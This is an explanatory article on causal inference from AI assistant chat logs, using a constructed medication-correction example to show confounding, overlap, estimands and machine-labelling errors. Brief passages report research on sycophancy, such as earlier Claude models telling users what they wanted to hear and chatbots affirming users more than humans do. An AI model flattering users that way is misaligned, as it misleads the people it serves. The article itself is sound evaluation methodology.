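# Estimating the Causal Effect of Assistant Interventions from Logged Conversations

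## What logged conversations record and why raw comparisons mislead

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do what users ask, but sometimes they act unasked, for example by correcting a mistaken belief, asking what the user meant, suggesting a break after a long session, or giving the number of a crisis line. Each of these acts is an intervention. Its causal effect on a user is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it.

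The best way to measure an intervention's effect is a randomized experiment. Often there isn't one, and the only evidence is the log of past conversations, with whatever was saved about the user, the system and the result. Assistants tend to intervene when something already looks wrong, so conversations with an intervention can turn out worse than those without one even if the intervention helps. Hospital records have the same problem. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients who take a life-saving drug can die more often than those who don't.

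### Interventions and who decides on them

Some interventions are proactive, meaning the assistant adds something the user did not request. The simplest example is an offer of further help. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 ChatGPT users. The model suggested a way to continue in about 43% of them, and users took up the suggestion in 18.3%. Clarifying questions are also proactive. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend should get questions and help weighing the decision, not a verdict. The same announcement introduced a pop-up for long sessions that reads "is this a good time for a break?"

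Other interventions are corrective, such as contradicting a user who has a fact wrong or referring a user who mentions suicide to a helpline. How readily the assistant does this varies a good deal between models. In late 2025 Anthropic had its models continue a broad set of older real conversations from the middle, where an earlier Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic thinks the differences come largely from how much each model's training stressed pushback. The logging policy is the rule, possibly random, that governed the assistant's behaviour while the log was accumulating. A log that omits the model version mixes several such policies.

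The model does not decide every intervention. Claude's replies follow from its training and from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. But a classifier, a small separate model that scans the conversation, triggers the crisis banner on Claude's website. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that the banner, once shown, does not reappear for about two hours.

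OpenAI has used a router, a component that chooses which model answers. In September 2025 it planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). The routing worked message by message, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Gizmodo later reported that OpenAI had stopped doing this, partly on the grounds that a newer default model handled such messages better. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which automated monitoring flags a possible danger of self-harm and trained human reviewers then decide whether to alert a friend or relative whom the user has named.

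Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, draw the boundary more narrowly. They sort an assistant's options into staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. For them an act is a proactive intervention only if four things hold:

- the system introduces something that the request did not already entail;
- it could have stayed silent or simply done the task;
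- it chose on the basis of beliefs about the user and the consequences;
- its aim includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or a benefit to a shared task.

A reminder on a preset timer fails this test, and so does a referral that a protocol requires. Excluding them makes statistical sense because, when a rule leaves the assistant no choice, the log contains no comparable conversation without the reminder or referral. Anyone who wants to know how reminders and referrals affect users will still count them as interventions.

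### What a log holds and lacks

Tang and colleagues also list what a usable record of each decision would contain: the user, the time, the information available to the system, the actions it could take, the action it chose, and the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. The record would also show whether the user saw, accepted, rejected or undid the action, and the immediate and long-term outcomes.

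A company could save all of this. Outsiders rarely see how much it does save, because companies seldom release internal logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of assistants changes over time, drew on records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that it describes as impossible to release. Users can demand copies of their own data under European privacy law, and these copies give an indirect view of what companies save. For ChatGPT, Karnam and colleagues list a user profile, the prompts and replies with their creation time and the model used, the user's ratings of replies, and uploaded files. The list does not include classifier scores or routing decisions.

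Those omissions matter because they concern the context, meaning everything recorded before the assistant decides whether to intervene. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one example. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to draw on "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes in rare cases of serious risk. A researcher who reads only the later transcript may see a cautious reply to a harmless-looking question and be unable to tell what prompted it.

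Public collections record even less. The best known is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's models on their own web page, without accounts, to people who agreed to have their chats collected. The first full release held about a million conversations, and a later one runs to July 2025. The page got its replies through OpenAI's programming interface, so banners and pop-ups from ChatGPT's own website could not appear there. WildChat can therefore show what a model wrote, but not what the rest of a commercial product did.

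For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users of five commercial assistants had made public. A third collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds a million conversations with 25 models on a single demonstration website. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used it with WildChat to estimate how users react when a model refuses a request, and encountered several gaps in the LMSYS-Chat-1M data.

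| Record | Link between one user's conversations | Times | Signs of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated ChatGPT exports | Full history of each donor | Yes | Later messages and conversations, some ratings |
| WildChat | Scrambled internet address | To the second | Later messages, no ratings |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | None | None | Later messages |
| ShareChat | Some platforms only | Each turn for ChatGPT and Grok only | Later messages in the shared conversation |

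None of the three public collections records the probability that the assistant would act as it did. Links between a user's conversations are weak even where they exist. Karnam and colleagues count nearly 95% of WildChat's users as having a single conversation, and a whole office or university may share one internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* dropped 677,000 WildChat conversations because of this risk. Individual conversations provide little more information, since only about 41% of those in the first WildChat release went past one exchange. In the others, the log records that the user left but not whether they were satisfied, offended or simply busy.

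The way conversations enter a collection can also bias comparisons. WildChat's users knew that researchers would read their chats, which may have changed what they typed. Its public release also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), and these are the most relevant ones for studying some interventions. Kireyev had to use a restricted version that includes them because they contained most of the useful variation in refusals. ShareChat avoids the first problem because its users decided to publish only after their conversations ended. But they probably published the successes, as Yan and colleagues concede. This seems the more serious problem for judging interventions, because the decision to share comes after the intervention and may depend on it. For example, a user who resented a correction has little reason to post the conversation.

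Finally, most of what researchers want to know happens outside the chat. Tang and colleagues compared 13 data sets and studies of proactive assistants, and none followed the same people over the long term. One covered 1,508 students for a whole semester but, by design, did not link queries to identities. Logs may also show that a user rejected a bad suggestion, but they don't show whether the user needed help when the assistant suggested nothing.

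### A constructed example

Take 100,000 conversations in each of which a user states a mistaken belief, say that it is safe to stop a prescribed medicine overnight. The example is constructed, and its numbers describe no real product. In 5,000 of the conversations, the high-risk ones, earlier messages suggest that the user is close to acting on the belief. The other 95,000 are routine, and the log marks which is which. The assistant corrects the user in 20% of the high-risk conversations and in 0.1% of the routine ones. The outcome is harmful if the user goes on to say that they will act on the belief. (Assume that the log labels corrections and outcomes without error, which real logs do not.)

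Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Write $Y(1)$ for the result if the assistant corrects the user and $Y(0)$ for the result if it does not, with 1 standing for harm and 0 for no harm. Let $A$ be 1 where the assistant did correct the user and 0 where it did not. The outcome in the log is then

$$Y = A\,Y(1) + (1-A)\,Y(0).$$

The formula gives only one of the two potential outcomes, and no log, however detailed, contains both for the same conversation. We can specify both in an invented example, where correction lowers the rate of harm from 40% to 30% in high-risk conversations and from 2% to 1% in routine ones.

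The average effect is the mean outcome if the assistant always intervened minus the mean outcome if it never did, over a stated set of conversations:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

Here the set is all 100,000 conversations. If the assistant corrected everyone, 2.45% of the conversations would end in harm, compared with 3.9% if it corrected no one. The average effect is a fall of 1.45 percentage points, made up of 0.5 from the high-risk conversations (5% of the total, times 10 points) and 0.95 from the routine ones (95%, times 1 point). This average is only one possible estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, distinguish several others, which arise because the user and the AI produce a conversation together.

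The propensity is the probability that the logging policy intervenes in a given context $x$:

$$e(x) = P(A = 1 \mid X = x).$$

This probability is 0.20 for a high-risk conversation and 0.001 for a routine one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so values between 0 and 1 are natural. Kireyev found cases in which the same model received an identical first message in two conversations and refused in one but complied in the other.

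Now suppose that an analyst ignores the risk mark and compares the corrected users with everyone else. The expected counts are these:

| | High-risk | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 1,000 | 95 | 1,095 |
| Harmful outcomes among them | 300 | 0.95 | 300.95 |
| Not corrected | 4,000 | 94,905 | 98,905 |
| Harmful outcomes among them | 1,600 | 1,898.1 | 3,498.1 |

Of the 1,095 conversations in which the user was corrected, about 301 (27.5%) end in harm. Of the other 98,905, about 3,498 (3.5%) do. Correction appears to raise the rate of harm by 24 percentage points, but it lowers the rate in every conversation type in the log, so a company that relied on this comparison would turn off a safeguard that works.

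The two groups differed before the assistant corrected anyone. High-risk conversations make up 91% of the corrected group and 4% of the other. Risk is therefore a confounder, something that affects both whether the assistant intervenes and what happens to the user. Confounding shows up as a difference in how the two groups would have fared with no intervention at all:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid A=1] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid A=0].$$

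Without correction, the users the assistant corrected would have come to harm 36.7% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the others, a difference of 33.2 points. Correction reduced that difference by 9.2 points, so in the raw comparison corrected users still come to harm 24 points more often. Comparing corrected and uncorrected users within high-risk conversations, and separately within routine ones, would recover the true reductions of 10 points and 1 point, but only because risk is the sole confounder here and the log records it.

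Such a comparison also needs something to compare. Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that both intervening and not intervening had a real chance in every context studied:

$$0 < e(x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ studied}.$$

The example barely meets the condition, since the log's evidence about correcting routine users comes from only 95 conversations, with about one harmful outcome. Real systems can violate it completely. For about two hours after a crisis banner appears on Claude's website, the propensity of another banner is zero, whatever the user writes. Propensities can also be too close to one. Kireyev studied Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model that refused 68% of the risky requests in the log. For nearly half of those requests, its estimated probability of refusing was above 0.9. So few comparable requests had received an answer that Kireyev left the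 model out of the main results.

The same study shows how a raw comparison can mislead. Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. With Koala-13b, another open model, users whose request was refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request shrank the gap to 3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Refusals were concentrated among risky requests, and people who make such requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. The same adjustment changed the estimate far less for the older versions of GPT-4, so a raw gap alone doesn't show how much of it is due to confounding.

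## Defining the intervention, the outcome and the comparison

In the constructed example, all corrections were alike, harm had one meaning, and the log recorded both without error. With a real log, an analyst has to decide what counts as a correction, what the correction replaced, and which outcome matters. Different decisions can produce different estimates from the same conversations, sometimes with opposite signs.

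### Five effects of a correction

Fresh and Shin start from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot. A researcher can randomly assign someone to a rude chatbot, but that person then helps to shape the conversation. In their example a therapist calms the chatbot down while an internet troll trades insults with it, so two people in the same condition have very different conversations. Fresh and Shin therefore define a separate effect for each thing that could have been otherwise. Five of their effects translate to corrections like this:

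| Effect of | Question about corrections | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How do users fare if they get the product version that corrects mistakes? | The version a user gets |
| A policy | What changes if one rule for correcting replaces another? | The rule behind every reply |
| One message, with the history fixed | What would a correction change at this point in this conversation? | A single reply |
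| A feature of the conversation | Does having a correction in it make a conversation end better? | Whether the conversation contains a correction |
| Cumulative exposure | What do four corrections do that one does not? | The total amount of correction |

The assignment effect averages over everyone who gets the new version, including users who never state a mistaken belief and so never see a correction. If one user in 50 states a mistaken belief, a 10-point fall in harm among those users is a 0.2-point fall among all users assigned.

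A product team deciding whether to release a change usually wants the policy effect. Suppose the team in the constructed example considers correcting all high-risk users instead of a fifth of them. This would add 4,000 corrections and prevent 400 harmful outcomes, lowering the overall rate of harm by 0.4 percentage points. The average effect of 1.45 points instead compares always correcting with never correcting, and nobody is proposing either. Fresh and Shin add the condition that the policy in one conversation must not depend on other conversations. An assistant with memory violates this condition, as do the safety summaries that ChatGPT carries over from earlier chats. In these cases, the analyst can treat a user's whole history with the assistant as the unit instead of a single conversation.

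A safety team that reviews a conversation with a bad ending is asking about one message. If $h$ is the history so far, $a$ a correction and $a'$ the reply that the assistant would otherwise give, the effect is

$$\tau(a,a' \mid h) = \mathbb{E}[Y(h,a) - Y(h,a')].$$

Almost every history is unique, so the log rarely has two conversations that are identical until the reply and then differ. Fresh and Shin suggest comparing histories that share a summary, such as their topic or tone. The risk mark in the constructed example is one such summary, and the reductions of 10 points and 1 point are message effects within two types of history. If high-risk conversations were twice as common but corrections had the same effect within each type, the average effect would be 1.9 points instead of 1.45.

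The effects of features and of cumulative exposure are harder to estimate because the user helps to produce both. Fresh and Shin give the total amount of factual correction as an example of exposure, but a user who keeps insisting on a mistake will receive more corrections than one who concedes at once, so the total partly measures stubbornness. Claims such as "corrections reduce harm" sound like claims about a feature, but most decisions require knowing only the effect of a policy, or of a message in the high-risk histories that a safety rule would cover.

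### Many replies under one label

An assistant can correct the belief about the medicine in one blunt sentence, in three paragraphs about withdrawal, or by asking what the user's doctor advised. Coding all three as $A=1$ treats them as the same intervention. Their wording, length and tone also vary together. A long correction probably contains more facts and more sympathy than a short one, so if long corrections work better, we cannot tell why from the log alone. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling. Randomizing between two messages does not solve the problem, because it shows which message works better but not which part of it made the difference.

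Bundling also makes the consistency assumption harder to justify. The equation for $Y$ in the constructed example relied on this assumption without stating it. Consistency means that the outcome after a correction equals $Y(1)$ whatever form the correction took. Suppose that half of the high-risk corrections were blunt and left the rate of harm at 40%, while the other half came with an explanation and lowered it to 20%. The logged rate among these corrected users would still be 30%, which is right for the mixture of wordings that the logging policy produced. A new model that only corrects bluntly would not lower the rate of harm, although the old estimate predicts a 10-point fall.

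The same words can be different treatments depending on the conversation before them. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot tells two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. The sentence sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronizing after a string of dismissive replies.

Researchers who study text as a treatment often replace the exact text with some property of it. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, studied people who edit a language model's drafts, so their treatment is the human's text, not the model's. They argue that the average effect of an exact text is of little use because most word sequences never occur, which violates overlap, and because a text that fits one context may make no sense in another, such as a line about a prince proposing to a princess in a story about animals.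 Their alternative, the incremental stylistic effect, is the rate at which the outcome changes as texts shift very slightly towards a style such as formality, averaged over all the edits that produce the same shift. The equivalent for an assistant would be the effect of correcting people a little more firmly.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to assistants' replies, describing them by latent features, such as factual correctness, that an analyst has to infer from the text. Overlap then has to hold only for the features, so firm and gentle corrections must both occur in each kind of context, but no particular sentence has to. This approach assumes that the chosen features capture everything about the reply that affects the outcome, and Fresh and Shin consider assumptions of this sort quite strong. Analysts can also have a generative model produce the treatment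 texts and use the model's internal representation of them in the estimate. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reviews this work, along with studies of how hard it is to change one aspect of a text without changing the rest.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that adjusting for the rest of the text can itself cause problems. Analysts often turn a text into a list of numbers and adjust for those. If the text includes the words that make it a correction, the numbers can be used to identify which conversations had one, and the estimated propensities move towards 0 and 1. The paper proves that if $R$ is the lowest error rate with which any classifier could detect the treatment from these numbers, the share of texts whose propensity lies between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$. For example, if $R$ is 1%, at most 10% of the texts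 can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

Their remedy is to delete or mask the words that define the treatment before computing the numbers, and this reduced bias in their simulations. In chat logs, the correction arrives in a separate message, so the analyst can solve part of the problem more simply by using only what came before it. Masking is still needed to separate the effect of correcting from the effect of the reply's length or tone. A company that plans to keep its current model may not need that separation, since it can estimate the effect of corrections as that model writes them.

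### What the correction replaces

The label $A=0$ also covers many different replies. An assistant that doesn't correct the user may answer some other part of the message, hedge, or agree that stopping the medicine is fine. Suppose that half of the uncorrected high-risk users get a neutral reply and 34% of them come to harm, while the other half get agreement and 46% of them come to harm. The average is the same 40% as before. With correction, 30% come to harm, which is 4 points better than with a neutral reply and 16 points better than with agreement. If a company's next model no longer agrees with mistaken users, the company should expect correction to reduce harm by only 4 points.

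The alternative may also be something outside the product. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the psychologist Ben Tappin reviews experiments in which the measured effect of a chatbot depended on what it was compared with. People who explored crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. Chatbots did better than scientific information written by experts in some studies and worse in others. In an experiment on loneliness, 15 minutes with GPT-3 helped about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube did not help. Most of these studies used models that are now old, so the effect sizes may have changed, but they still depend on the comparison.

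Tappin makes the same point about a study in *Science* that found that chatbots that flatter users are harmful. In one of its experiments, the comparison chatbot had instructions to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study also found that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than humans do, but the humans were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, who might well be less indulgent than a user's friends.

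The relevant alternatives to a correction include saying nothing about the error, a weaker model's reply, a web search and advice from a friend who is a nurse. A log can help with the first two comparisons if it contains suitable conversations. It excludes people who asked the friend instead of using the assistant, so it can't show whether the assistant leaves people better informed than they would have been without it. Some users in both groups do get outside help, since an uncorrected user may look up the medicine before writing again. If most users would look it up anyway, the measured effect of correcting them will be small, even if the correction is good.

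The choice of baseline has legal consequences too. Tappin notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause people to take a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". It could refer to what the user would have decided with no AI, with another version of the same AI, or after talking to someone else.

### Ratings, transcripts and later behaviour

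Ratings are the most convenient outcome, but few users give them. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, treat the ratings that users never gave as missing data. They combine a prediction of each missing rating with weights based on how likely each user was to leave one. This works if the data are "missing at random", meaning that among users and exchanges that look the same in the record, the decision to rate is unrelated to what the rating would be. Everyone must also have had some chance of rating. They also group conversations by user when they calculate uncertainty, because 20 identical scores that one user gives for the same reason are closer to one observation than to 20.

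Interventions make the missing-at-random assumption doubtful, because a correction can affect whether users leave a rating as well as what they think of the conversation. Suppose the assistant corrects 1,000 users, of whom 600 are content and 400 are annoyed. If 2% of the content users and 10% of the annoyed users leave a rating, the log will contain 12 good ratings and 40 bad ones, so only 23% of the ratings will be positive even though 60% of the users were content. No adjustment for the recorded context will fix this if annoyance itself makes users more likely to rate. Even a complete set of ratings would be a doubtful measure of benefit, since users can give a high rating to a conversation that weakens their judgment.

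Signals inside the transcript are available for more conversations, and the constructed example uses one of them, whether the user later says they will act on the mistaken belief. A user who closes the window after being corrected never says this, so they count as unharmed. If a correction persuaded nobody but made a quarter of the high-risk users leave before mentioning their plans, the recorded rate of harm would fall from 40% to 30%. This is the same fall that the example attributes to correction, but just as many people would have stopped their medicine.

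Users can also express many good intentions in a transcript. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, from a field experiment on Reddit. Working with the moderators of seven communities, the researchers invited 7,393 people who had just had a toxic comment removed to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour online, and 893 agreed. They randomly assigned 553 of these people to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that had no conversation. The experiment ran in two waves between August 2023 and April 2024, using GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4.

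In the first wave, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many users found them condescending, so for the second wave the researchers asked for a more casual tone and opened with broader questions about online conversation. Among people who answered the opening question, 12% of conversations in the first wave and 34% in the second included some self-reflection. Hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%. Some users thanked the chatbot, and some promised to spread less toxicity.

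Foote and colleagues then compared each person's public comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. They measured average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, the amount of activity and whether moderators removed another comment, and in the second wave they also tracked suspensions. None of these differed significantly from the control group. The estimated change in the chance of another removal was −2.4 percentage points in the first wave (95% confidence interval −13.2 to +8.4) and +0.2 points in the second (−8.0 to +8.5). The experiment is therefore consistent with a modest benefit but provides no evidence of the large one that the transcripts might suggest.

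People who had reflective conversations did not improve more than other participants either. People who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to turn hostile, so Foote and colleagues suspect that many of those who reflected already rarely misbehaved. Others may have told the chatbot what seemed to be expected, or meant what they said but failed to follow through. Someone who had only the chat log would have judged the second wave a clear success.

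The experiment measures the effect of assignment, since it counts people who never answered the chatbot's opening question. Its results apply only to the 12% of invited users who agreed to take part. Comparing the two waves gives weaker evidence than comparing with the control group, because the invitation, the opening question and the instructions to the chatbot all changed between waves. The share of people who accepted the invitation also fell from 20% to 9%, so the second wave's better conversations may partly reflect who agreed to take part.

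### Errors in machine-made labels

Nobody can read 100,000 conversations by hand, so analysts ask a classifier, now often a language model, to flag the ones that contain a correction. Suppose that the classifier finds 90% of corrections and wrongly flags 0.5% of other conversations. That sounds excellent. Among the 95,000 routine conversations in the constructed example, it gives these expected counts:

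| Routine conversations | Corrected | Not corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85.5 | 474.5 | 560 |
| Not flagged | 9.5 | 94,430.5 | 94,440 |

About 85% of the flagged conversations contain no correction. Real corrections are so rare here that a small error rate among the other 94,905 conversations produces more false flags than correct ones. As a result, 1.85% of the flagged users come to harm, compared with 2.00% of the rest. The estimated reduction is 0.15 percentage points, while the true reduction is 1 percentage point.

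Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives the general rule. Within a context $x$, let FDR be the share of flagged conversations that were not really corrected, and FOR the share of unflagged ones that were. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the gap that the analyst sees is

$$\hat\tau(x) = \{1 - \text{FDR}(x) - \text{FOR}(x)\}\,\tau(x).$$

For routine conversations the multiplier is 0.15, so the measured reduction is only 15% of the true one. For high-risk conversations, where corrections are common, FDR is 2.2% and FOR is 2.5%, so the measured reduction is 9.5 points instead of 10. Across all conversations, the measured average reduction is 0.62 points instead of 1.45. A larger log would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias, because the classifier's errors grow along with the log.

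Classification errors related to the outcome can do more than shrink the estimated effect. Suppose the classifier reads the whole transcript and tends to infer a correction when the user sounds defiant. The conversations it wrongly flags would then include more users who intend to go ahead. If 4% of those conversations ended in harm instead of 2%, the harm rate among flagged routine users would be 3.5%, and correction would appear to raise harm by about 1.6 percentage points.

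Farahat found errors of this kind in a language model's labels for 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements, which it had classified as remote or not. The model rarely labelled a job remote when it wasn't, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid better than those it caught. The estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was therefore nearly 40% too low. Checking only the advertisements labelled remote, which is the usual test, would have found very few mistakes.

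The common remedy is to have people label a sample by hand. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares three ways of using such a sample. Analysts can discard the machine labels and use only the human ones, which is safe but wastes most of the data. They can overwrite machine labels with human ones where both exist, which leaves the errors everywhere else. Or they can use the sample to estimate how wrong the machine labels are and subtract the error. In the simplest version of this last approach, let $\hat A_i$ be the machine label of conversation $i$, $A_i$ the human one, $S$ the hand-labelled sample, and $q_i$ the known probability of choosing conversation $i$ for it. The corrected count is

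$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{A_i - \hat A_i}{q_i}.$$

In the routine conversations, the first sum is 560 and the second averages −465, which add up to 95, the true number. The same calculation, with each label multiplied by the outcome, recovers the number of harmful outcomes among corrected users. Dividing that by the number of corrected users gives the correct rate of 1%. The method works regardless of how the classifier errs, provided the human labels are right and every conversation had some chance of being selected.

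Egami and colleagues developed a more refined version in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It is designed for machine-labelled outcomes, such as whether a user sounds determined to act, and not for machine-labelled treatments. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan show in *Large Language Models* (2024) that adding machine labels improves on using the hand-labelled sample alone only if the labels are accurate enough. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using the labelling model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels can also affect precision.

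Choosing which conversations to read matters as much as the formula. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of a collection. A random 5% of the routine conversations, or 4,750, would contain about five real corrections. Reading all 560 flagged conversations would find about 86, leaving nine or ten among the 94,440 unflagged ones. If the team reads 1,000 of the unflagged conversations, it will probably find no corrections, but if it finds one, that one would represent 94 conversations and more than double the estimated number of corrections. Farahat therefore samples flagged and unflagged records separately within each type of context, and reads the most records where missed corrections are likely.

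Readers should also not know the outcome. In Farahat's data, a person who could see the salary appeared to judge remote status partly by pay, though the evidence was not conclusive. With chat logs, this means cutting each transcript off after the assistant's reply, for both the human readers and the classifier.

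## Confounding and what must be in the log to remove it

Comparing like with like works in the constructed example because risk is the only confounder and the log marks it. With a real log, an analyst who adjusts for a context $X$ has to assume that, among conversations with the same $X$, the decision to correct is unrelated to how the user would fare either way:

$$A \perp \{Y(0), Y(1)\} \mid X.$$

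Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness. No amount of data can confirm it, because it concerns both potential outcomes and the log records only one of them for each conversation. Researchers in medicine or education defend it by arguing that they recorded everything the doctors or teachers took into account, but there is a stronger argument for AI assistants.

### The argument from the model's complete input

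A language model computes a probability for each possible next word from the text it receives, then draws one at random. Anything about the user that affects the reply has to reach the model through that text, whereas a doctor may notice that a patient looks pale and never write it down. Suppose two users type exactly the same messages about stopping their medicine, but one has a sister who is a nurse and will talk her out of it. The sister lowers the risk of harm, but she can't affect the chance of a correction if nobody mentions her. Among conversations with identical input, corrected and uncorrected users should therefore be equally likely to have such a sister, and the same is true of every other unmentioned trait.

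The decision is $A = g(H, \varepsilon)$, where $H$ is the complete input, $g$ is the model and $\varepsilon$ is the random draw. Since $\varepsilon$ is independent of the user, unconfoundedness holds with $X = H$.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) makes this a formal assumption for "stateless generative systems", whose output depends on the input and internal randomness but not on who is asking. The stored context must then include every input that affected the model's behaviour at the time. The paper studies users' choice of model. A reader who likes concise summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate its summaries more highly, so comparing models by their average ratings is misleading. This problem does not arise when an analyst compares two replies that the same model gave to the same input.

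Jin and Syrgkanis limit the assumption to a single exchange and say that it fails over several rounds, where the user helps write the conversation and the user's unrecorded traits therefore affect it directly. But an analyst who studies one reply can treat all earlier turns as part of the input, which makes the argument work again. Fresh and Shin are more doubtful, because the history a researcher has may miss changes in a user's beliefs or engagement that affect both the next message and the outcome. In their framework, though, the distribution of the AI's next message depends only on the history and the policy. A user's fading interest can affect that message only through the history, so their objection applies to analysts who have only an incomplete or summarized history, as most do.

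The argument also requires some randomness in how the model chooses its replies. If a company sets the model to always choose the most probable word, the same input will normally get the same reply, leaving no different replies to compare.

### What breaks the argument in practice

Models often receive more than the visible conversation, and other systems may intervene as well. Each of the following omissions could turn into a confounder:

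| Missing from the log | How it could affect corrections | How the users could differ |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A pharmacy's app tells the model to correct mistakes about medicines | More of them take prescribed medicine |
| Memory of earlier chats | A note that the user once stopped a medicine abruptly makes the model more cautious | They may do it again |
| Model version | A newer version corrects more often | Paying subscribers get it first |
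| Classifier scores | A high score triggers a warning or a switch to another model | The score uses age or account history |

If a classifier reads only the conversation, the transcript contains everything it used, but a fixed threshold leaves no overlap, since every conversation above it gets the warning and none below it does. If the classifier also uses account data, two users with identical transcripts can get different treatment for a reason related to their risk. The argument does not apply to human reviewers, such as those who decide whether ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact, because, like the doctor, they may act on impressions they never record.

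Analysts outside the company usually have only the transcript. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025), which is about medical decisions, warns that text often lacks explicit information about key confounders. For an assistant's own replies, this matters only if the model had the missing information. For example, a nurse in the user's family does not bias the estimate if neither the model nor the analyst knows about her.

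WildChat's records are sparse, but the transcript probably contains nearly everything the model received, because WildChat bypassed ChatGPT's accounts and website. By this standard, a donated ChatGPT export is worse, because it lacks the classifier scores and routing decisions that may have affected the reply.

### The price of adjusting for the whole text

Hardly any two long inputs are identical, so even with a complete log the analyst has to predict from the text which conversations contain a correction. The better the prediction, the closer the propensities come to 0 or 1. Recording more about each conversation therefore makes a hidden confounder less likely but also reduces overlap, which makes estimates less precise.

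*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe this conflict is. Many modern estimators need strict overlap for their guarantees of accuracy, meaning that every propensity must lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell treated from untreated cases with an accuracy above $1-\eta$. So if a classifier can predict from the earlier text, with 95% accuracy, whether a conversation contains a correction, some propensities must lie outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

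Strict overlap also limits how different the two groups can be on average. Suppose that half of the conversations contain a correction and that the analyst describes each text with $p$ unrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within both groups. If $\mu_{1k}$ and $\mu_{0k}$ are the group means of the $k$-th number, then

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}|\mu_{1k}-\mu_{0k}| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}.$$

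For $\eta = 0.1$ the right-hand side is about $2.67/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 numbers and 0.027 with 10,000. The two groups would have to look almost as similar as in a randomized experiment, which is unlikely when the assistant intervenes because something looks wrong. The limit is much looser if the numbers all reflect a few underlying traits and are therefore strongly correlated.

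Analysts often respond by trimming, which means dropping conversations with extreme propensities. This can discard most of the log, as follows from a limit that D'Amour and colleagues proved and Neubrander and colleagues later applied to text. If the best possible classifier errs on 2% of conversations, trimming to propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 would discard at least 80% of the log, and the estimate would describe only the rest.

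This conflict may be less severe for assistants. D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap can hold with any number of covariates if they affect treatment only through a summary that leaves treatment sufficiently random. Randomly sampling a model's replies can meet this condition. If a model would correct a certain message in 20% of attempts, facts about the user that it never received can't change that probability. A company can regenerate replies to check whether its model's propensities are well away from 0 and 1. An analyst who has to estimate them from text may get values more extreme than the true ones.

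*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) demonstrated this in a simulation. Treatment depended on one hidden trait, and everyone had a real chance of either treatment. The analyst saw many sparse clues to the trait, much like the words in a text. The estimated propensities often fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and this happened more often as the number of clues grew.

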